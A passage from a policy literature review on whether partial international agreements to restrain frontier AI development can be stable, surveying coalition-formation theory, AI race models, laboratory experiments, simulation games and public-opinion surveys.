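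Iverson (2024) partly avoids this problem with two classes of member. The first sets its own carbon price, and the second must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. In his model, the United States and the European Union are the only stable first-class members. This arrangement achieves a third of the emission cuts that would be best for the world, or four and a half times what countries would cut without coordination.

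The penalty is the weak point in these results. Nordhaus assumes that countries change trade law to allow the tariffs and that nobody retaliates. He also warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage the trading system. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts whether powerful trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate.

For AI, the obvious club benefit is access to advanced chips. But refusing to sell chips costs the seller money, whereas in Nordhaus's model a small tariff makes the country that imposes it better off, so a chip club would probably need more members than a tariff club before joining became attractive. It would also have little leverage over a state that could make enough of its own chips.

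### A catastrophe with a known threshold

In the cases discussed so far, each state's restraint makes everyone a little safer. Some dangers may instead do little harm up to a certain point and cause disaster beyond it. Scott Barrett's 2013 paper *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* found that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know where that point is and if avoiding disaster is worth far more than it costs. If they are unsure where it is, coordination usually collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes much less difference.

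In the ten-state example, suppose a catastrophe will occur and every state will lose 20 unless at least eight of them hold back. Once eight have agreed to hold back, none of them will leave, even without a penalty, because a state that left would save 3.5 and lose 21. The states only need to settle which eight will hold back and be confident that the others will do their part. A minimum participation clause of eight could help with that.

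Now suppose nobody knows how many states must hold back, and any number from one to ten is equally likely. Each additional state's restraint lowers the risk by ten percentage points. That is worth 2 to every state, on top of the usual benefit of 1, but the total is less than the 3.5 a state loses by holding back. States therefore free ride again, and the stable membership falls to two, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. This happens even though every state knows they would all be far better off if everyone held back.

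Even with a known threshold, membership might not be stable. Nordhaus, who left thresholds out of his model, notes that several different combinations of countries could keep the world below a threshold. He thinks such a coalition might survive one country leaving, but not several countries joining and leaving together.

Frontier AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Drafters can write a computing limit into a treaty, but nobody has shown that catastrophe lies just above it. A state that believes the danger begins far above the limit can exceed the limit without expecting to cause a disaster. Better evidence about where dangerous capabilities begin could therefore make an agreement easier to sustain, even if it changed nobody's view of how bad the worst outcome would be.

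### Whether to start small

If a treaty has to suit its least enthusiastic member, each new member can weaken it. The founders then have to choose between more members and stronger commitments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* for admitting states in stages, according to their preferences.

In a simple example, five states choose how strict a rule should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred levels are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If all five decide by majority vote, they settle on 6. If the three that want the strictest rules start without the others, they settle on 8, and the other two can then join at that level or stay out.

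The founders must also protect the rule after the others join, since three of the five members would then like to loosen it. Requiring four votes for any change would keep the rule at 8. Downs and colleagues call this kind of outcome a "structure-induced equilibrium", meaning that the institution's procedures keep it in place.

This still doesn't explain why a state that prefers a level of 2 would join an agreement set at 8. If it benefits from the others' restraint without joining, it will probably stay out. Starting small works best when the founders can withhold something from outsiders, so it combines well with a club.

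Michael Gilligan's 2004 article *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* traces the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels, a state that wants a level of 2 can promise 2 while the others keep to 8 or 10, so admitting it doesn't weaken their commitments.

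How much that helps depends on what an AI agreement is for. States could promise different amounts of money for safety testing, or share incident reports in different detail, without undermining each other much. But if the agreement limits training and one member allows larger training runs than the rest, developers may move there, causing leakage within the agreement.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) ask when states should restrict membership. They offer three conjectures, which they derive from general reasoning about rational states rather than from a formal model.

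In theory, agreements are likely to restrict membership more when members have strong incentives to cheat. A small group can more easily deny benefits to those who don't contribute. In a larger group, an unreliable member can also disrupt cooperation among the reliable ones, who may have to suspend it to punish that member. Restricting membership only makes sense if the members can keep the benefits to themselves.

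They also expect restricted membership when states are unsure what others want, because a demanding entry requirement, such as changing domestic law, deters states that don't intend to comply. If joining requires little, membership reveals very little about a state's intentions. They expect broader membership when the main dispute is over who gets what, because more members allow more trades and make each state worry less about how it compares with any one rival.

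These conjectures conflict when applied to AI. A small group with demanding entry requirements looks sensible, because the incentives to cheat on a limit could be strong and the United States and China have reason to doubt each other's intentions. But a group that excluded either country would lose much of its purpose. Both would have to be able to meet the requirements, and meeting them would still have to reveal something about each country's intentions, as admitting inspectors would.

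Cheating matters less when countries share research or agree on test methods, and there is little reason to keep anyone out. A single agreement covering every task would have to apply one membership rule to tasks that need different ones. *Stable Coalitions* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2002) also lists whether membership is open or exclusive among the assumptions that the size of a stable coalition depends on.

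### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

The assumption that states are equal is the least realistic. In the ten-state example, any four states can be the members, but for AI it matters a great deal which four join. FAO notes that when countries differ, there may be more than one stable membership. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model in which large groups of unequal countries were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. An AI treaty could also grow by including such countries.

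Inequality between states also makes the small coalition paradox less discouraging. Two out of ten equal states would cover a fifth of the problem, while the United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. The theory doesn't suggest that a coalition of two is too large to be stable. But each country would have to value the benefits of joint restraint more than what it gives up by restraining itself, and counting chips or companies would not reveal whether it does.

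The payoffs are uncertain. Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, so they won't agree on what restraint is worth. An outsider may also gain from leakage or from the chance to catch up, and the ten-state example includes neither.

A gain of this kind can remove the tipping point even when it is only half as large as the penalty. Suppose an outsider still loses 0.5 for each restrained member but also gains 0.25 for each one from the chance to get ahead. With nine others in, joining gives 6.5 and staying out gives 6.75, so the last state stays out. With fewer members, a state has even less reason to join. Models built for AI races give this competitive advantage a much larger role.

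The example also assumes that everyone can see who complies. A member that cheated in secret would get 9, compared with 6.5 for complying. If the others caught it and treated it as an outsider, it would get 4.5. A member therefore does better on average by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is at least 56 per cent. Large data centres may be easy enough to find, but inspectors would also have to find smuggled chips and work out how the chips they had found were being used.

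## What models of AI races say about partial agreements

In most of the economic models, an outsider gains by letting others do the work. In an AI race, an outsider may also hope to win, and its carelessness may hurt everyone, including the members. Researchers have published formal models of such races since at least 2013, but few cover agreements that only some developers join. Some vary the number of competitors but include no agreement. Others have only two players, so an agreement includes both or neither. Only two of the models discussed here deal with partial membership directly, one of them from an informal online post, and the rest have only indirect implications for it.

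### How the number of competitors affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

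A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When μ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, but with n equal teams that is only one case in n, so the more teams there are, the less each expects its own precautions to matter. The two effects balance at a precaution level of s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

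With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams take full precautions, while five teams run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If every team knows everyone's capability, the risks are 42 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for five. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

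The model has no agreement in it, but Armstrong and colleagues do recommend encouraging teams to merge. If we treat the members of an agreement as one merged team, the formula gives a rough idea of what outsiders do to it. Take ten teams that know nobody's capability, with e and μ both equal to 1. The risk is 90 per cent. If eight merge, three teams remain and the risk is 67 per cent. If nine merge it is 50 per cent, and if all ten do it is zero. More than half of the possible gain comes from bringing in the last outsider. (The calculation gives the merged team no more capability than any other, which is unrealistic.)

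*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to this model. Firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, so losing the race matters less. If the winner gives away half, and firms value money given away at 80 per cent of money kept, enmity falls by 44 per cent. Firms often do better by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. But the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so the model doesn't cover partial agreements.

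*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of model, in which teams copy what has worked well for others. A team can follow safety procedures, which take time and money, or ignore them and work s times as fast. Ignoring them carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the team's gains. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it.

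When the prize is close and large, the teams would do better if all were safe than if none were, as long as p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where N is the number of teams and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the first threshold is 33 per cent for any number of teams, while the second is 78 per cent for two teams and 94 per cent for five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Between the two thresholds, the teams ignore safety even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

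Their payoffs also imply that a lone outsider has more to gain from cutting corners when more of its competitors are holding back. Suppose four of five teams have committed to safety. If the fifth is safe too, it can expect a fifth of the prize. If it cuts corners, it gets the whole prize, and sooner, unless disaster strikes. Cutting corners is therefore the better choice unless the risk of disaster, p, is above 1 − 1/(Ns), or about 87 per cent. With only one safe rival, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

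When the prize is far off, teams care more about their regular income than about finishing first, and safe behaviour is common unless the risks and the chance of getting caught are both low. An agreement may be easier to widen while few developers think they are close to winning.

### Restraint between two rivals

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm can set its development speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate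 β with its rival's.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for the firms as the actual risk from racing forever.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race at all times |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival will keep racing regardless, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. If the rival will also slow down when it catches up, both firms stay at the safety threshold from then on and do better than in a race.

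In this middle range, each firm can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response. Secrecy weakens the threat. If a firm's rival sees its progress only when it releases a model, after a delay of L, the firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival responds. With a one-year delay and g = 0.5, that lead is half a year's worth of racing. The paper suggests that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help. If the hazard is high enough, however, the firms can keep pacing no matter how long the delay is.

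This model has only two firms, but the effect of adding a third is fairly clear. The danger depends only on the most capable firm, so if a third firm races regardless of what the others do, the first two can delay the danger but not prevent it, which gives them less reason to hold back. A third firm that is behind may be harmless for a while. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up and only then slows down, so members of an agreement could tolerate an outsider that is behind if they expected it to join once it caught up.

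*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries can keep to an agreement to pause. Each can resume development in secret, and monitoring the other costs money. The agreement can work as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would take less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other country less time to respond.

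In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

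Gan finds that restraint by the leading country alone can raise the world's risk of catastrophe. A monthly ceiling on risk in that country makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but also slows it late in the process, which lets a racing follower catch up when both have very capable systems. The follower takes longer to catch up if it can learn less from the leader. In Gan's example, such learning accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

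These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the follower's six-month lag and the initial 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 per cent is the value that makes those two assumptions consistent. The warning about one-sided restraint also depends on the follower racing throughout. Still, the warning is a serious objection to a treaty that binds the leader and leaves out its closest rival.

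### When a leading state gains by joining

The leading state has the most to give up, so it may be the hardest to bring in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game between two states that can each race or pause, to find the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of chips that could verify compliance with a treaty, includes a simpler calculation.

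They set the value of cooperating under the treaty at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The treaty is better than racing if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With their example values of W = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, a state keeps to the treaty unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. They designed this condition for a member considering cheating, where quick detection keeps the chance of winning low. They then apply it to the decision to join, where the leader's head start makes that chance high from the outset.

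Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might plausibly join. With their example values it wouldn't, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, while the treaty is worth 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent in the example. Otherwise, as they suggest, the weaker state could offer it concessions. The weaker state has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth only 0.27 to it. If value can be transferred between them, it could give the leader 0.1 of its share of the treaty. The leader would then get 1.1 and the weaker state 0.9, and both would prefer the treaty to a race.

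They point out that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival state as no better than a catastrophe. A state that would much rather lose than perish has more reason to race, because losing is not as bad for it.

The condition also assumes that two members are enough to remove the danger. Suppose the leader puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.96 to it, so it joins if the treaty removes the danger. But if other states could still cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10 per cent, the treaty is worth only 0.9, and the leader stays out. The risk from a state that neither member can control may therefore determine whether the two reach an agreement. This is a reason not to ignore smaller outsiders, but only if they could cause a catastrophe.

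### How much must be covered before joining pays

An informal online post from August 2026 directly addresses how much of the industry must be in an agreement before a developer gains by joining. The author reports having no formal training in computer science or game theory, and used AI to check the reasoning and calculations. The post is useful as an illustration but not as evidence about real developers.

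The idea is that membership becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. A developer joins only if coverage is above

c* = (C + p·F − V₀)/ΔV.

The symbols mean the following:

- c* is the necessary coverage.
- C is the developer's cost of following the rules.
- p is the probability that a developer that follows the rules suffers a penalty by mistake.
- F is the loss from a penalty, such as a fine or a withdrawn licence.
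- V₀ is the value of membership at zero coverage.
- ΔV is the extra value of membership at full coverage.

The post uses C = 0.20, p = 0.06, F = 1.46, V₀ = 0 and ΔV = 0.80. A member's expected cost is therefore 0.20 + 0.06 × 1.46, or about 0.288. Dividing by 0.80 gives c* = 0.36, another tipping point, but measured in capacity instead of the number of members. A developer stays out at 30 per cent coverage, where membership is worth 0.24, and joins at 60 per cent, where it is worth 0.48.

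A penalty can be too small or too large. In the post's example, with 60 per cent coverage, it must be at least 1.02 to deter cheating, but above 4.67 the risk of being penalised by mistake deters honest developers from joining. Doubling the penalty from 1.46 would raise the necessary coverage from 36 to 47 per cent. Catching more cheats doesn't have this drawback, and making fewer mistakes lowers the necessary coverage.

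The weakest assumption is that staying outside is worth nothing however many others join, which leaves out free riding. If outsiders received half the benefit that coverage brings members, the threshold would rise from 36 to 72 per cent. If they received all of it, no level of coverage would be enough. But if membership were worth 0.29 from the start, the first developer would join without waiting for anyone. Founders should probably look for a club benefit that doesn't depend on a large membership.

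Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, similarly proposes an intermediary that helps pairs of AI companies share computing power, data and research, and charges a fee that it spends on safety research. Participation is voluntary, and companies use the intermediary if its fee is lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. For example, suppose a deal is worth 4 to two companies together and would cost them 5 to arrange on their own. If the intermediary charges 1, each company gains 1.5.

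The two companies might later deal with each other directly to avoid the fee. The intermediary can discourage this by threatening to exclude them from future deals, which works better when it has many deals to offer. But the scheme can do some good with very few participants, because even the first fee pays for some safety research.

But sharing resources also speeds up the race, and some of the research might too. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work makes AI more capable, arranging more deals doesn't solve the problem. The companies in the model also never promise to slow down. The model is therefore a reason to think a small group can start paying for safety research, but it has little bearing on whether a small group can limit development.

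### When any one developer can cause the harm

An example with invented numbers shows how much outsiders matter if a single developer can cause a disaster for everyone. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent.

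Now suppose an agreement reduces each member's risk to 0.5 per cent. If all ten join, the combined risk is 5 per cent. If only eight join and the other two stay at 5 per cent each, it is 13 per cent. But the outsiders may hurry because they see a chance to get ahead. If their risk rises to 15 per cent each, the combined risk is 31 per cent.

| Developers inside | Total risk if outsiders stay at 5% | Total risk if outsiders hurry and reach 15% |
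|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | (no agreement to react to) |
| 5 | 25% | 57% |
| 7 | 17% | 41% |
| 8 | 13% | 31% |
| 9 | 9% | 19% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |

If the outsiders don't change their behaviour, an agreement among eight of the ten achieves about three-quarters of the reduction in risk that all ten would. A partial agreement can therefore be useful even though one reckless outsider could still cause a disaster.

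In this model, each new member reduces the total risk slightly more than the one before, because making one developer safer helps more when the others are less likely to cause a disaster. The first five members reduce the risk by about 16 percentage points and the last five by about 20.

If outsiders hurry, a small agreement can be worse than none. An agreement with five members would raise the total risk from 40 to 57 per cent, and one with seven would leave it roughly unchanged. Even an agreement with eight members would raise the total if the risk from each of the two outsiders went above 21 per cent. Outsiders could also become safer, for instance by copying methods that the members publish. If their risk fell to 2 per cent each, the total with eight members would be 8 per cent.

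The order in which developers join matters much more if they pose unequal risks. Suppose two leaders have a 15 per cent risk each and the other eight have 1 per cent each, for a total risk of 33 per cent. The total falls to 9 per cent if only the two leaders join, and to 31 per cent if only the other eight join. In this case, most of the benefit comes early only if the most dangerous developers join first.

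Treating the developers' risks as independent is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods and could all overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw would cause a disaster at any developer that hadn't taken enough care. The total risk would then equal the risk of the least careful developer. It would stay at 5 per cent until all ten developers had joined, then fall to 0.5 per cent.

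## Laboratory experiments, simulation games and opinion surveys

The models so far assume that each state or company pursues its own payoff and expects the others to do the same. Economists have tested parts of this by paying people, mostly students, to play similar games. Groups of four usually wanted either an agreement that included everyone or no agreement at all, which the simplest theory doesn't predict. In groups of ten, agreements stayed close to the predicted three members unless the members could set their own terms.

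### Why small groups want everyone in

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment with 164 people in Amsterdam. Of these, 88 played 20 rounds in groups of four that could form an organisation. The rest played without that option.

Each of the four players starts a round with 20 points and can put any number of them into a common fund. Every point contributed gives each player 0.4 points, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor gets back less than they put in. Before contributing, players say whether they are willing to join an organisation whose members must contribute all their points. Those who are willing then learn how many others are, and vote on whether to form the organisation, which a single no vote prevents. Outsiders keep their own points and still get their share of the fund.

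The table shows the payoffs if nobody pays in voluntarily. Members also share a running cost of 2 points.

| Members | Points for each member | Points for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | |

Two members would do worse than with no organisation, but three would do slightly better. A fourth player would get 31.5 points by joining the other three and 44 by staying out, so the theory predicts three members. In another version of the game, each point contributed gave every player 0.65 points, and the theory predicted two members.

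Real groups went well beyond this. All four players belonged to 79 of the 95 organisations formed with the lower return (83 per cent) and 90 of the 132 formed with the higher return (68 per cent). Both shares rose over the 20 rounds, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

Much of this was due to the vote. In an earlier version of the paper (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006), when all four players were willing, groups went ahead 69 per cent of the time with the lower return and 91 per cent with the higher one. When one or two players held out, the rates fell below 23 and 38 per cent respectively.

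These refusals change what a holdout can expect. Suppose that, in the game with the lower return, three players are willing to join and the fourth is deciding. If the fourth stays out, they have at most a 23 per cent chance of getting 44 points and otherwise get 20, for an average of no more than 25.5. If they join, they have a 69 per cent chance of getting 31.5 points and otherwise get 20, for an average of 27.9. Joining is therefore better on average, even though free riding on a working organisation earns far more.

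The "grand stable coalition" that Tulkens described depends on members being willing to give up their own gains to punish a free rider, and people in the laboratory often were. With the higher return, three players who refused to go ahead without the fourth each gave up 18 of the 38 points they could have had.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness. If members have a strong enough dislike of earning less than a free rider, full membership can become the only stable outcome. But many attempts to form an organisation fail. With the lower return, groups ended 57 per cent of rounds without one, though failures became less common with practice.

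Governments may react similarly. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans. A Dutch government advisory council later advised against sticking too tightly to the Kyoto targets, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified. But fairness is only one possible reason. Another is that an agreement achieves less without a very large emitter, whereas in the experiment each player's points did the same amount of good.

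Requiring fewer members may not help drafters avoid failure. Gerber, an economist at the University of Hamburg, and her co-authors compared three rules. One required everyone to take part, one accepted partial participation, and one tried for everyone first and fell back on partial participation if that failed. Groups did not form more institutions under the weaker rules, and requiring everyone worked best.

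That supports a minimum participation clause with a high threshold, at least where members are few and equal. It is weaker support for requiring every state to ratify an AI treaty, since each state would then have a veto.

### Groups of ten and the terms of membership

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, used larger groups and a game much closer to Barrett's model of environmental treaties. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten and tested five sets of rules, each with 100 students. The students played two practice rounds and then ten paid rounds.

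| Rules | Average number of members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half as much | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members propose minimum contributions, and the lowest binds them | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part, and the lowest proposal binds them | 10 | 22.1 |

Where members had to do what was best for the coalition, the average of 3.50 was close to the predicted three. Over all ten rounds, these coalitions produced no more than players did without a coalition, although they did a little better in the last five.

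The result for the lighter duty suggests that weakening an agreement may not attract more members. In theory, halving members' obligations should double the stable membership from three to six. In the experiment, it attracted no additional members, so the only effect was that members did less.

Membership did rise, to about five, when members could negotiate the minimum. They learned how many had joined before making their proposals, so they could propose a low minimum if few others had joined. Larger coalitions tended to settle for less than would have been best for them, and players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. This is again the trade-off between breadth and depth, but here total contributions still rose.

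*Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the published version, nevertheless draws a pessimistic conclusion. Voluntary coalitions did less well than groups in which everyone had to take part, and no one can compel sovereign states to take part. Changing how members vote may not help much either. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared coalitions that decided by unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority. The required majority affected breadth and depth but made no significant difference to overall welfare.

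Group size may explain why groups of four insisted on full membership while groups of ten did not, since a single holdout matters less in a larger group. But the rules also differed. Kosfeld's players could back out after seeing who else was willing, while Dannenberg's players were committed as soon as they joined if duties were fixed. Membership rose when Dannenberg's players could limit their commitment after seeing how many had joined.

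An AI agreement could give states similar protection by letting them sign first and settle the level of restraint once they know who else has signed, or by including a minimum participation clause. The experiments counted members without regard to who they were, so they don't show whether naming particular states in such a clause would work better than setting a number.

### When players know where disaster begins

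The theory also predicts that a known threshold for catastrophe makes cooperation much easier. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. The students were automatically members of their group, so they chose how much to contribute but not whether to join.

Each student in a group of ten could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for the group. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost about €15. The threshold was 150 chips in half of the groups and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 in the other half. The experimenters also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss. Before buying chips, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

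When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, but none of the 20 groups facing an unknown threshold did. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of those groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

The payoffs explain the contrast. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips saves €5, but if everyone else buys 15, the group falls short and the player loses €15. With an unknown threshold, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would gain if everyone bought more.

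Talking beforehand didn't solve this. Groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher targets, and their members pledged slightly more, but they bought only about half the chips they had pledged. About four in five of these players broke their promises. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

Still, the two groups that failed with a known threshold each failed because one player bought far fewer chips than promised. A group that aims for exactly the number it needs has no margin for such a shortfall. Negotiators of an AI agreement in the same position might want more restraint, or more members, than the agreement strictly needs.

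Reducing the uncertainty helps only if it falls far enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their second experiment strongly supported this. Under the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the range of possible thresholds would have to shrink from 100 chips to about 16 before the last expensive chip was worth buying. Halving the range to 50 would raise that chip's value to its buyer only from €0.20 to €0.35.

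Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Evidence that some AI capability could be catastrophic might therefore encourage some restraint before anyone can say where the danger begins, though that restraint might not be enough.

### People and language models in AI races

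Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) turned an AI race into a two-person game based on the same line of models as Han and colleagues' work on AI regulation.

In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward one step, while unsafe development moves them one and a half steps and earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead wins 100 points, or the players split the prize if they are level. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

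Players in this game can gain a lot from a little recklessness. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, including half of the prize. If one of them is unsafe just once, that player takes a 10 per cent risk of losing everything but gets an average of about 99 points, while the other gets about 9. Staying safe therefore depends heavily on trusting the other player to do the same.

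The experiment's 341 participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time over the first five rounds. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so or if they were behind, and their first choice tended to predict later ones. Their choices did not clearly differ between the versions with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate test beforehand barely predicted how they would play.

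If developers behave similarly, an outsider that gets ahead could lead members to take more risks too. An agreement might reduce this danger by letting members see how far ahead the outsider is, so that they don't react to a lead that doesn't exist. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it had no agreement for players to join and no third player outside one.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to between three and five companies, but with language models as the players. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model chose unsafe development steadily more often as companies were added, and the difference between the two models was much larger than any effect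 of group size.

Even the small changes are hard to interpret. Adding a company also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer, so Pham and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of having more competitors. Another change to the instructions, telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models they tested this way.

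Language models playing these games also may not understand them. In a separate check, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Games in which language models play companies are poor evidence about how companies behave and no evidence about how governments do. For now, the prediction that more competitors make a race less safe rests on the formal models.

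### Role-playing the race

Role-playing games give participants more freedom than laboratory experiments do, but give researchers much less control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held from September 2020 to July 2024. In this game, teams represent the governments of countries such as the United States and China, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen.

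They reported that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals, which usually happened only when governments intervened, for instance by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it less priority internally. They usually ended up in a bloc with their home state. If that is realistic, the fastest way to bring a developer into an agreement may be through its government.

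Players often deceived each other even when they had agreed to slow down, and stealing model weights or secret methods was among the most frequent moves. In many games, the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its most powerful AI. Outsiders therefore have options, such as theft and military force, that the economic models leave out. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires a promise that states with opposing ideologies can keep their autonomy. Such a promise might also give a state that expects to lose the race a reason to join.

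These findings are the impressions of three people who ran the games and helped design them, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. How often players made a move may reflect the game's rules more than how governments would behave. The roles were also mainly those of leading states and companies, so the sessions provide little evidence about what a large group of middle powers could do.

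### Whether the public cares who else joins

Governments also have to think about voters, who may object to restraint if other countries don't share it. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to judge climate agreements with different costs, memberships and penalties. Support was higher when more countries took part, when the agreement cost less, and when it included a small penalty for countries that missed their targets.

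People may prefer a wide agreement because it seems fairer or because they expect it to work better. A wide climate agreement usually has both advantages, but an AI agreement can have many members and still cover little computing power. A survey could separate the two motives by independently varying the number of members and whether the United States or China takes part. If voters mainly care about the number of members, a government could win support for an agreement that does very little.

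### Small stakes, equal players and visible choices

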